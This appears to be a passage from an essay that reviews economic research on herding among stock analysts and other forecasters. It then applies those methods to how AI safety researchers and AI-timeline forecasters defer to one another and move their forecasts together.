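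Much AI safety work is on the slow end of that scale. It may take years to learn whether an agenda would help control AI systems far more capable than today's, but hiring committees and funders have to decide now. Agreement with respected people is then evidence of ability, though weaker evidence if able researchers make independent mistakes. In the example, if able people are right 80 percent of the time, the chance that Omar is able would rise to 54 percent if he agreed and fall to 45 percent if he disagreed. But other researchers can try to replicate an experiment within weeks, and a forecast about next year's models can be checked next year, so the pressure to agree should be weaker on such questions.

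The small number of evaluators in the field probably also matters. A dissenter in a large field may eventually find a department or funder that shares her doubts. Outside the AI companies, a safety researcher has only a handful of grantmakers to approach, and they may well ask the same senior people for advice. If those people favour an agenda, an applicant has reason to favour it too. Agreeing with them is most tempting for a junior researcher who needs a job, since she has little track record and may not know how able she is.

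Still, research evaluators can read the work, which employers in the models can't do. A committee that can recognise an excellent paper on an unpopular topic doesn't need to infer ability from the choice of topic. Personal fit also makes that choice a weaker sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider managers who each face a separate project, so one manager's choice contains no information about another's prospects. If able managers also make independent mistakes, the herding disappears. Similarly, few people would think less of a mathematician who chooses agent foundations because it suits her, even if a programmer chose interpretability. Personal fit is a weaker reason for differing on timelines, because forecasters who define AGI in the same way are all trying to predict the same date.

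Researchers are also rewarded for novelty. Someone who founds or names an agenda can expect citations from everyone who later joins it, and perhaps an organisation of her own. These rewards may well be worth more than three times what a competent follower gets. But a founder needs followers, so the incentives to stand out and to agree can work together. A few people start agendas, and many others join those that respected people have endorsed. The reward for naming an agenda also encourages people to describe familiar work as new, so a field can look more varied than it is.

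### Predictions, not findings

The predictions below are derived from the models and have not been shown to hold for AI safety researchers. Their predictions often conflict, so the table separates what to expect when agreeing makes a researcher look more able from what to expect when standing out does.

| Group | Prediction if agreement pays | Prediction if standing out pays |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors seeking posts | They choose agendas that likely employers already favour, and state timelines closer to the employers' than their private ones | They make bold claims early and exaggerate how new their work is |
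| Seniors | They disagree with others more than juniors do, since one mistake does them less harm | They defend the positions that made their names, even against new evidence |
| Forecasters with public records | They stay near the consensus on distant questions, and closer to their private views on questions that resolve soon | They spread out when attention goes to whoever comes closest |
| People with secure funding | Their public views are close to their private ones, and they work on less popular agendas | Their public forecasts become less extreme once they no longer need attention |

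The predictions conflict most sharply for juniors. We would expect juniors to conform if they are unsure of their ability and mainly need to seem competent, but to be bold if they need to seem like fast learners. Following the same people over time could help test these predictions. After getting a permanent post, a junior who had conformed for the sake of a job should move away from her employer's views, while one who had been bold for the sake of a job should become less willing to change her mind.

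A senior researcher who thinks independently of others can still be stubborn about her own past views. She might disagree with everyone else's timeline and still revise her own too little. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* gives two reasons to expect people with strong reputations to herd less. They trust their private signals more, and a bad outcome harms them less. The second reason also applies to people with secure funding, even if they are not famous.

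If Zwiebel's reasoning applies to AI safety, conformity should be highest among researchers with intermediate security, those whose grants are up for renewal and who would probably pass an ordinary review. Researchers with long grants have less to lose by trying an unproven agenda, and so do people who expect to leave the field anyway. A study that compared only juniors with seniors could miss this pattern.

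A public record should encourage forecasters to be honest only if it scores them over many questions. If readers remember only the person who predicted a breakthrough to the month, forecasting becomes a contest, and the sensible strategy is to pick a date nobody else has picked. Secure funding doesn't make people fully independent, because they can still rely on the same data as everyone else or follow colleagues who they think know more.

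Economists have tested some of these ideas on stock analysts, whose forecasts resolve quickly and whose careers are easier to trace. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 1998) found that older analysts deviate more from the consensus than younger ones. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding after analysts change jobs.

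## How do economists test for herding among analysts, and what have they found?

Stock analysts at brokerages are convenient to test for herding because they publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share under their own names, and the companies report the true figures within months. Analysts also publish recommendations, usually on a five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy. Databases record each forecast, its date and the analyst's employer. But Reveley, Shanaev and colleagues (2023) reviewed about three decades of this research in *Analyst herding—whether, why, and when?* and found no agreement on what causes analysts to herd, or even on whether they do.

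### Why a narrow spread proves nothing

Measuring how closely forecasts bunch around the consensus doesn't work as a test for herding. Forecasts also bunch when analysts share evidence, and analysts with poor evidence of their own should stay close to everyone else.

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, show that distance from the consensus can be a misleading measure of herding. Suppose Nadia's own evidence is as reliable as the consensus, so her most accurate forecast would give it half the weight. She gives it only 40 percent, which is herding. Felix's evidence is much less reliable and deserves 10 percent of the weight, but he gives it 15 percent, which is anti-herding. If their evidence differs from the consensus by the same amount, Nadia's forecast will still be farther from the consensus than Felix's.

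If *h* is the weight an analyst should give the evidence, *k* is the weight the analyst gives it and σ is the typical error of the consensus, a forecast's typical distance from the consensus is σ*k*/√*h*. That distance is 5.7 cents for Nadia and 4.7 cents for Felix, so anyone who ranked them by distance would call Felix the herder. Chen and Jiang found a similar pattern in real earnings forecasts. More able analysts made forecasts further from the consensus, but less able analysts overweighted their own evidence more.

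A wide spread of forecasts doesn't prove that forecasters are acting independently either. In February 2008, forecasts of US housing starts (the number of new homes builders begin work on) ranged from 0.59 million to 1.3 million. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, argue that some of the disagreement among such forecasters arose because people deliberately moved their forecasts away from each other's.

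The same spread of forecasts can also mean different things in different groups of forecasters. *Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News*, which covers 25 US economic indicators, finds that closer agreement among forecasts went with a stronger market reaction to the official figure when most forecasters were inexperienced, and a weaker reaction when most were experienced. The paper's explanation is that inexperienced forecasters agree because they all rely on the same noisy public information, so their agreement is a poor guide to the official figure.

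### Do bold analysts lose their jobs?

The spread of forecasts alone doesn't show whether analysts are herding, so some economists have tested whether analysts have a motive to herd. If analysts herd to protect their reputations, we would expect employers to punish those who depart from the consensus, and the analysts with the most to fear from punishment to depart from it least.

In the 2000 version of their study, Hong and colleagues found that brokerages were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate forecasts. They found the same for bold forecasts, even after they allowed for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early, and revised their forecasts more often, as we would expect if they were afraid of being wrong alone.

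Dismissals of analysts who made bold forecasts are better evidence that career pressure causes herding than the closeness of junior analysts' forecasts to the consensus. Juniors may have weaker evidence, in which case they should stay near the consensus even if nobody would punish them for leaving it. The dismissals are harder to explain without such pressure, but managers may be dismissing analysts for careless work rather than boldness. Managers can see how carefully a forecast was made, while economists usually have data only on the forecast and the outcome.

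*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classifies a forecast as bold if it is above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. For example, if an analyst's last forecast was $1.00 and the consensus is now $1.10, moving to $1.15 or $0.95 would be bold, and moving to $1.05 would be herding.

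Clement and Tse found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate. This may mean that herding analysts suppress useful information, but the same pattern would appear if every analyst were honest and only some had new information. Under their definition, an analyst is herding even if she moves her forecast from $1.00 to $1.05 because she has sensibly learned from her colleagues.

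Clement and Tse also found that an analyst's revision predicted the remaining error in her forecast better when she was herding than when she was bold. This suggests that herding analysts suppressed some of their information, moving their forecasts less than it warranted. However, analysts who are slow to absorb news would produce a similar pattern.

Some career incentives push analysts away from the consensus. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job. When an analyst's brokerage had underwritten the company's shares (managed their sale to investors), her career depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. A measure that treats optimistic and pessimistic departures from the consensus alike doesn't capture this incentive to be optimistic.

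Analysts also compete for places on "all-star" lists and for rewards within their firms. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, found that between 1991 and 2007, analysts who were behind partway through the contest were more likely than those ahead to become bolder. The effect was stronger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts. Junior analysts may therefore be cautious when they are worried about keeping their jobs but become bolder when they fall behind in the rankings.

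At least one finding suggests that employers dislike both excessive boldness and imitation. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business reports research by Oya Altinkiliç in which analysts were less likely to be promoted if their reports were too bold or too optimistic, or if they merely piggybacked on earlier reports.

### The S statistic

A better test would compare each published forecast with what the analyst privately believed. Nobody can observe that belief, but *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) shows how to detect a gap between the two from the eventual outcomes.

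Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00. An analyst who has seen the consensus and has her own evidence concludes that earnings are equally likely to be above or below $1.20, which is her median forecast. If she publishes her median forecast, she will be too high half the time and too low half the time. This is true however much her evidence overlaps with other analysts' evidence, because she has already taken the consensus into account.

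If she herds, she might publish $1.10 instead, and her forecast will then be too high less than half the time. If she anti-herds and publishes $1.30, it will be too high more than half the time. The reverse is true for analysts whose forecasts are below the consensus.

The S statistic is the average of two conditional probabilities:

- *P*₁ is the probability that the outcome is below the forecast, given that the forecast is above the consensus.
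- *P*₂ is the probability that the outcome is above the forecast, given that the forecast is below the consensus.

The test statistic is *S* = (*P*₁ + *P*₂)/2, calculated without forecasts that are exactly right. Both probabilities measure how often a forecast that departs from the consensus overshoots the outcome in the same direction. Honest median forecasts give *S* = 0.5. A lower value indicates herding, and a higher value indicates anti-herding.

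Taking the average protects the test against common shocks. Suppose 200 honest forecasts include 120 above the consensus and 80 below it, and an unexpected boom then raises everyone's earnings. If only 36 of the 120 high forecasts turn out too high, *P*₁ falls to 30 percent. If 56 of the 80 low forecasts turn out too low, *P*₂ rises to 70 percent. The average is still 50 percent. If we had pooled all 200 forecasts instead, we would have found that 92, or 46 percent, overshot, and we might have wrongly inferred herding.

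Systematic optimism cancels out in the same way, since it makes high forecasts turn out too high more often and low forecasts turn out too low less often. The cancellation is exact only if both probabilities change by the same amount. Even with this cancellation, the test needs many different outcomes to be informative, because a hundred forecasts of one company's earnings share a single outcome.

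The test has two limits. It detects only departures from what a forecaster should have concluded, so people who learn sensibly from each other score one half, however similar their forecasts become. It also assumes that forecasters have seen the consensus. Suppose two equally reliable forecasters work separately, and one predicts 90 while the other predicts 110. The best estimate given both numbers is 100, so each forecast is probably too far from the average. S would be above one half, even though neither forecaster was trying to stand out. Pierdzioch and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasters in their housing survey answer at the same time and so may not know the consensus.

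### Analysts who overshoot

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that they move their forecasts further from the consensus than their private information justifies. Their earnings forecasts tended to be too high when they were above the consensus and too low when they were below it.

Chen and Jiang reached a similar conclusion from about 1.37 million earnings forecasts by 5,306 analysts between 1985 and 2001. One of their tests checks whether a forecast's distance from the consensus predicts its error, which it shouldn't if the forecaster is honest. The predicted error is (1 − *h*/*k*) times the distance, so if Felix and Nadia each forecast 6 cents above the consensus, we should expect Felix to be 2 cents too high and Nadia to be 1.5 cents too low. On average, real analysts were like Felix, and their forecasts were too far from the consensus.

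Analysts gave their own evidence too much weight when it was more favourable than the consensus. When it was less favourable, they overweighted it less, and sometimes gave it too little weight. The S statistic averages the two probabilities, which removes the effect of common shocks but can also hide this difference. If *P*₁ is 65 percent and *P*₂ is 45 percent, S is 55 percent, which suggests anti-herding even though the pessimists may be herding.

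Forecasts can overshoot because analysts exaggerate deliberately or because they trust themselves too much, and S can't be used to distinguish the two. Chen and Jiang tried to separate these explanations by examining when analysts exaggerate most. Analysts did so more for heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast can bring in more commissions. They exaggerated less early in their careers, when mistakes do more damage to a reputation, and less when the company was about to report. Sincere overconfidence would not obviously vary with incentives in this way. Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives matter more, though they do not rule out overconfidence in some analysts.

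Forecasters outside the stock market also exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Pierdzioch and colleagues applied the S test to more than 20,000 forecasts of housing starts, most of them covering 1989 to 2009. S was significantly above one half, which indicates anti-herding, in Canada, Japan and the United States, for forecasts of both the current year and the next. In Canada and the United States, forecasts were less accurate when anti-herding was stronger. *A Note on Forecasting Emerging Market Exchange Rates* (2012), by the same economists, also reports anti-herding.

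Clements (2014), in *Do US Macroeconomics Forecasters Exaggerate Their Differences?*, found that forecasters of US growth and inflation tended to exaggerate their differences at most forecast horizons but to herd at the shortest one.

### How random error can look like herding

Clements later became more sceptical of such findings. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows that common tests can indicate herding even when forecasters ignore each other. One such test checks whether forecasters far from the consensus tend to move toward it at their next revision.

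Suppose the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2 percent, and one forecaster, who never looks at the consensus, says 3 percent because of an arbitrary judgement about consumer spending. Next quarter she makes a new arbitrary judgement, which will probably be less extreme, so her forecast will probably be closer to 2 percent. The revision test counts this change as a move toward the consensus.

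People who update late cause the same problem. If bad news has already lowered most forecasts from 3 percent to 2 percent, a forecaster who reads the news a month later will also lower hers from 3 to 2. She will seem to be copying the others, even though she is responding only to the news.

The S statistic gives the opposite result for these forecasters. The forecaster who said 3 percent was above the consensus for no good reason, so her forecast was probably too high and counts toward anti-herding. The table compares the tests, assuming everyone has seen the consensus.

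| What forecasters do | Distance from the consensus | Revision test | S statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give their own evidence the right weight | Small if the evidence is weak, large if it is strong | Usually no herding | One half |
| Make random errors of judgement | Larger than it should be | Herding | Above one half |
| Update late | Larger than it should be until they catch up | Herding | Above one half |
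| Shade their forecasts toward the consensus | Smaller than it should be | Herding | Below one half |

Only the S statistic separates shading from error, but real forecasters may do both, and the two can cancel out and leave S at one half. A score above one half shows that whatever pushes forecasts too far from the consensus is stronger than whatever pulls them toward it. Some forecasters may still be shading toward the consensus.

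Random error seems especially likely in forecasts of a whole economy. A stock analyst might learn something about a company that her rivals don't know, but everyone who forecasts US growth reads the same official statistics. When Clements applied the herding tests to US survey forecasts of inflation and growth from 1981 to 2013, the results did not support herding. The forecasters seemed to differ mainly because of individual quirks or different information about an economy that none of them could observe precisely.

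Evidence of herding can depend heavily on the choice of test. In the European Central Bank working paper *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar from 1995 to 2024, with 40 to 50 forecasters for a typical currency. When they compared revisions with the current consensus, 86 percent of cases suggested herding, but only 44 percent gave a significant result when they used the previous consensus.

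The previous consensus is the fairer comparison because forecasters could have seen it. The current consensus already reflects news that arrived in the meantime, so forecasters who react to that news will appear to move toward each other. When Allayioti and Garratt looked at forecast errors instead of revisions, 51 percent of cases showed neither herding nor anti-herding, and most of the rest pointed to anti-herding. The S statistic also leaned toward anti-herding. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the disagreement among forecasters to differing views and random error.

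Allayioti and Garratt tested whether people copy each other more when they are unsure, using measures of market volatility, policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk. They found that none of these made much difference.

### How share prices respond to recommendations

Recommendations have no official outcome to check them against, so the S statistic is of little use. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, used the stock market's reaction instead. If investors know that analysts are reluctant to leave the consensus, they should infer that an analyst who does so has strong evidence, and the share price should move more. If they think analysts like to exaggerate their differences, they should discount such recommendations, and the price should move less.

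Jegadeesh and Kim collected 49,255 one-step changes in analysts' recommendations from 1993 to 2005. On the day of the change, upgrades raised the share price by an average of 2.03 percent relative to the market, and downgrades lowered it by 3.14 percent. Prices rose a further 0.75 percentage points after an upgrade for each step the new recommendation was above the consensus, and fell a further 0.75 points after a downgrade for each step it was below. An upgrade to "buy" would therefore raise the price by about 1.5 points more if other analysts said "hold" than if they said "strong buy".

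The difference is large compared with the average reaction, and it suggests that investors believe analysts herd. The effect was stronger for downgrades, perhaps because an analyst particularly dislikes being the only one with bad news. It was also stronger for analysts at large brokerages, and weaker when analysts already disagreed. An analyst's experience did not affect it.

An analyst who moves toward the consensus may just be repeating old news, which would have little effect on prices even if nobody herded. Jegadeesh and Kim left out changes made within five days of another analyst's and changes around earnings announcements, and the results stayed much the same. This makes the old-news explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out, because an analyst can still repeat old news a week later.

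The method also measures herding through investors' beliefs, so it works only if investors judge analysts correctly. There is some evidence that they do. If the market had at first overlooked the herding, prices should have kept adjusting, but the extra effect was not significantly different after two months or six. Because investors seem to allow for herding in recommendations, Jegadeesh and Kim doubt that it destabilises share prices.

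### What happens when brokerages merge

All of these tests compare analysts who may differ in unmeasured ways. A natural experiment avoids some of this problem by using an event that changes the analysts' situation for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. For example, when two brokerages that cover the same company merge, they often don't need both analysts, so fewer people forecast that company's earnings.

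*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) uses such mergers to test a prediction from game theory. As the number of analysts grows, the spread of their forecasts should shrink if they want to be close to each other and widen if they want to be different. The number matters because a single analyst moves the average more in a small group. If one of two analysts raises her forecast by 10 cents, the average rises by 5 cents, so she ends up only 5 cents further from it. In a group of twenty, she ends up 9.5 cents further away. Analysts who want to be close to the others therefore have more reason to stay near the average in a large group, and those who want to be different have more reason to move away from it.

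The study found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd, especially when few analysts initially covered the company. This is surprising because Bernhardt and colleagues found anti-herding in the same kind of earnings forecasts.

Mergers change more than the number of analysts, though. Those who stay may be better than those who leave, and may have just watched colleagues being dismissed. Competition also weakens. Reveley and colleagues report that two earlier studies, by Hong and Kacperczyk and by Wang and colleagues, found more herding after mergers. Those studies treat herding as growing when analysts have fewer rivals, while the 2023 study infers a constant wish to agree from how the spread changes with the number of analysts. Both could be right, but they use mergers to measure different things.

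### Better individuals, worse averages

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* examines the case where analysts are honest but look at each other's forecasts before making their own. It uses records of what people did before they submitted earnings forecasts, and finds that seeing other people's forecasts made individuals more accurate but the consensus less accurate.

When analysts use each other's forecasts, each can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose ten analysts each have independent evidence that is typically wrong by 10 cents. If they forecast separately, the average of their forecasts is typically wrong by 3.2 cents. If the other nine see the first analyst's forecast and each sensibly averages it with their own evidence, their individual errors typically fall to about 7 cents. But the typical error of the average rises to 5.7 cents, because the first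 analyst's mistake is part of all ten forecasts.

Each of the nine analysts has made the best forecast she could from what she saw, so S would be one half, which indicates no herding. Yet anyone who relied on the average forecast would have been better off if the analysts had never seen each other's work. An S of one half therefore doesn't show that a group's forecasts are independent.

Reveley and colleagues came closer to measuring independence directly, using more than 85,000 target prices (analysts' predictions of a share's price a year ahead) for companies on the London Stock Exchange. If analysts' errors were independent, the average target should become more accurate as more analysts contributed. The researchers found that the errors were too correlated for this to happen, particularly when at least five analysts followed a company, and concluded that analysts herd.

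Their own data show why that conclusion is too strong. At the end of 2019, 25 analysts had an average price target of 26.58 for one energy company. A year later, after the pandemic began, its share price was 12.98. All 25 could have been badly wrong without copying anyone. The researchers found similar results in other years and after several statistical checks, so the pandemic does not explain everything. But each share has only one year-end price, and any surprise in that price affects every analyst's error, so the test is better at detecting correlated errors than at identifying their cause.

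### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they have used "herding" to mean moving toward the consensus, staying close to it, or giving it more weight than it deserves. Jegadeesh and Kim point out that the early studies of earnings forecasts mostly measured closeness and found herding. Later studies that allowed for shared information mostly found anti-herding. The change in method is a more likely explanation for the different results than a change in how analysts behave, and the later methods are better suited to detecting suppressed evidence.

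What analysts publish also matters. Earnings forecasts are precise numbers that a company soon confirms or refutes, while a recommendation has only five possible values and no date on which it becomes right or wrong. In the cascade models, coarse choices hide more private information, and in the reputational models, people have more reason to agree when outcomes arrive late. So analysts might well exaggerate in their earnings forecasts and herd in their recommendations, as the studies by Bernhardt and colleagues and by Jegadeesh and Kim suggest. Even the same kind of forecaster may behave differently on different questions. *Financial Markets Forecasts Revisited* (Fujiwara, Ichiue and colleagues, 2012) found that Japanese professionals' past forecasts influenced their new ones, but differently for share prices and bond yields.

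The findings about inexperienced analysts seem the most contradictory. Hong and colleagues found that these analysts stay close to the consensus. Jegadeesh and Kim cite Zitzewitz's finding that they exaggerate their differences from the consensus, once the test accounts for how much they know. But Chen and Jiang found that analysts distort their forecasts less at the start of their careers than later on.

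The first two results can both be true. Like Felix, a junior analyst with little evidence of her own may stay within a few cents of everyone else and still stray further from the consensus than that evidence justifies. Zitzewitz's result is harder to reconcile with Chen and Jiang's, since both studies account for the quality of analysts' information. So even with more than a million dated forecasts to examine, economists have not settled whether young analysts hide what they know. There is stronger evidence that employers punish young analysts for boldness than that the analysts respond by suppressing their views.

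## How far do forecasts of AI progress depend on one another?

AI forecasters sometimes say whom they follow, whereas economists mostly have to infer from published numbers whether analysts followed each other. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums popular with effective altruists and AI safety researchers answered a survey about deference on AI timelines. Deference means adopting another person's view because of who holds it, without judging the argument oneself. Respondents named the three people they deferred to most, in order. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of the rest.

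The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who deferred to all three may have been relying on little more than one source, and would have been double counting if they treated the three as independent.

The survey shows whom people deferred to, but not how much. Someone who adopted Cotra's median would have given the same answer as someone who shifted their own by a few months because of hers. Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, so the 91 respondents were probably more interested in timelines than most forum users. They may also have overstated their independence, since people on these forums admire independent thinking. One respondent later wrote that they may have claimed an independent view when much of it came from the people around them.

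### An influential forecast and its mistake

Cotra's best-known forecast was *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a human, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of the brain. She then estimated how quickly AI developers' supply of computation was growing, and counted better algorithms as extra supply because they get more out of the same hardware. By her estimate, supply would meet the requirement in about the 2050s.

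That now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post reviewing the forecast, traces most of the error to one number. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but later data put the figure nearer 200 percent. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Combined with some smaller errors, this meant that the effective supply of computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the rate she expected and 12 years at the actual one.

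In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. This brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043, but Davidson, like Cotra, had underestimated algorithmic progress. When John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data, it gave 2030. Because Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were ten years apart, they may have looked more independent than they were.

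People could also inherit the mistake without reading the report. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland had roughly similar timelines to Karnofsky's in 2021, with an even chance of transformative AI by 2060. Karnofsky had used *Biological Anchors* as one of several sources. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described by Rose Hadshar, one team wrote that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question for a long time, and gave Cotra as an example.

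This was reasonable advice. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. That now looks more accurate than 2060, the date the tournament's superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) gave for a similar milestone. Deferring to someone better informed can make each person more accurate while making the group's errors more alike, as happened with the stock analysts who saw each other's forecasts.

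### Forecasts that move together

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how forecasts have changed since 2023. It covers 13 people, FutureSearch itself and the community on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their forecast dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

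Herding could explain why these forecasts move together. Many of the forecasters know each other and read each other's forecasts, and someone who doesn't update when everyone else does may look out of touch. The tracker's author even writes that a hunch about how other people will soon update is a reason to update now.

Forecasters also all saw the same AI models come out. FutureSearch links the early shifts in forecasts to the excitement after ChatGPT, and the 2026 shifts to rapid progress at Anthropic. Suppose eight people updated their forecasts in early 2026 without seeing one another's. If each was equally likely to move either way, all eight would move in the same direction once in 128 times. But if the news was striking enough to give a careful forecaster a 90 percent chance of moving to an earlier date, all eight would do so 43 percent of the time.

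Knowing the order in which people changed their forecasts would help distinguish between these explanations, but the tracker rounds all forecasts to four dates. Its author also chose whom to include, and some of those people define AGI rather differently from the others.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have left a more detailed record. They now work together at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The table gives their median dates for AGI and the reasons Lifland remembers for changing his.

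| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap | Lifland's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years | Held a view similar to Karnofsky's |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years | AI did better than expected on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years | Probably fast progress, and perhaps Cotra's revised forecast |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years | At least partly, time spent around people with shorter timelines |
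| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years | Early results from a new model of AI progress, and a benchmark |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years | Later results from that model |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 years | A replacement model |

The gap shrank from 31 years to three almost entirely because Lifland moved toward Kokotajlo. This could be deference, but Lifland had already made 22 of his 29 years of change by January 2024, when the first draft of *AI 2027* was only starting. He attributes only one later change, of three years, even partly to the people around him. He may underestimate their influence, since people notice arguments more easily than social pressure. Still, Kokotajlo expected fast progress early on and was right, so we would expect an independent forecaster to move toward him too.

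In February 2025, Kokotajlo in turn moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. When one forecaster evaluates and accepts another's argument, their forecasts become less independent, even though this is not deference.

### Shared inputs

Many forecasters use the same benchmark from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures each system's time horizon, the length of software task that the system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes human professionals. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. This was a smaller jump than Greenblatt had thought possible. Kokotajlo said in the same month that he broadly agreed with Greenblatt's view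 of timelines, and put his own median at the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model also originally relied on METR's time horizons.

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will be able to automate research after its time horizon doubles five more times, and another thinks it will take ten doublings. They have never met, but both simply extrapolate the same trend.

| Doublings needed | Wait if the horizon doubles every 210 days | Wait if it doubles every 135 days |
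|---|---|---|
| Five | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Ten | 5.8 years | 3.7 years |

When METR reports faster doubling, both forecasters move their forecasts earlier and the gap between them shrinks by about a year. If the trend slows again, both move their forecasts later and the gap grows. Forecasts may therefore move together and converge without either forecaster copying the other. The same effect may explain why the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland narrowed while both were expecting faster progress and widened when they pushed their forecasts later during 2025.

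The shared benchmark may also become less reliable. In a recent update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the skills AI systems need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure.

In November 2026, a single report moved several prominent forecasts within days. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The next day, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". By November 9, Mowshowitz (2026) had written in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards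 Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had "updated many towards shorter timelines".

The AI Futures Project followed on November 10 with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change.

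This looks like a clear case of forecasters reacting to the same news. METR's estimate was a real surprise, since the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to so much acceleration by November. But the forecasters also talked to each other. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

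Outsiders also had to take part of the report on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Forecasters who changed their timelines because of the report were therefore both responding to news and deferring to METR. Trusting METR may be reasonable, but if METR misread the redacted evidence, all of these forecasts will share the same error.

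Lifland and colleagues also list several simple extrapolations, most of which put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Earlier in the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a less demanding milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

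Metaculus forecasts have changed in much the same way. The median forecast for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that the February 2026 median was two years later than the median a year earlier. By mid-2026, the median was November 2030. A crowd's median can also change because different people start forecasting, so these shifts don't show how much any one person's forecast changed.

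Language models could become another shared input if many forecasters ask them for advice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula for correlated forecasts, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of that correlation would arise between any uncertain forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes all of them wrong at once.

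Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear sign that the models had pulled human forecasts toward their own. But the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and it covered just the first few months after the release, when the models were much weaker than the ones forecasters can consult now.

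### How much forecasters still disagree

Forecasts differ considerably among AI experts in general, whereas they should be nearly identical if everyone deferred to the same few people. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that began with 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving or helping to solve, by 2040, a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics), while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

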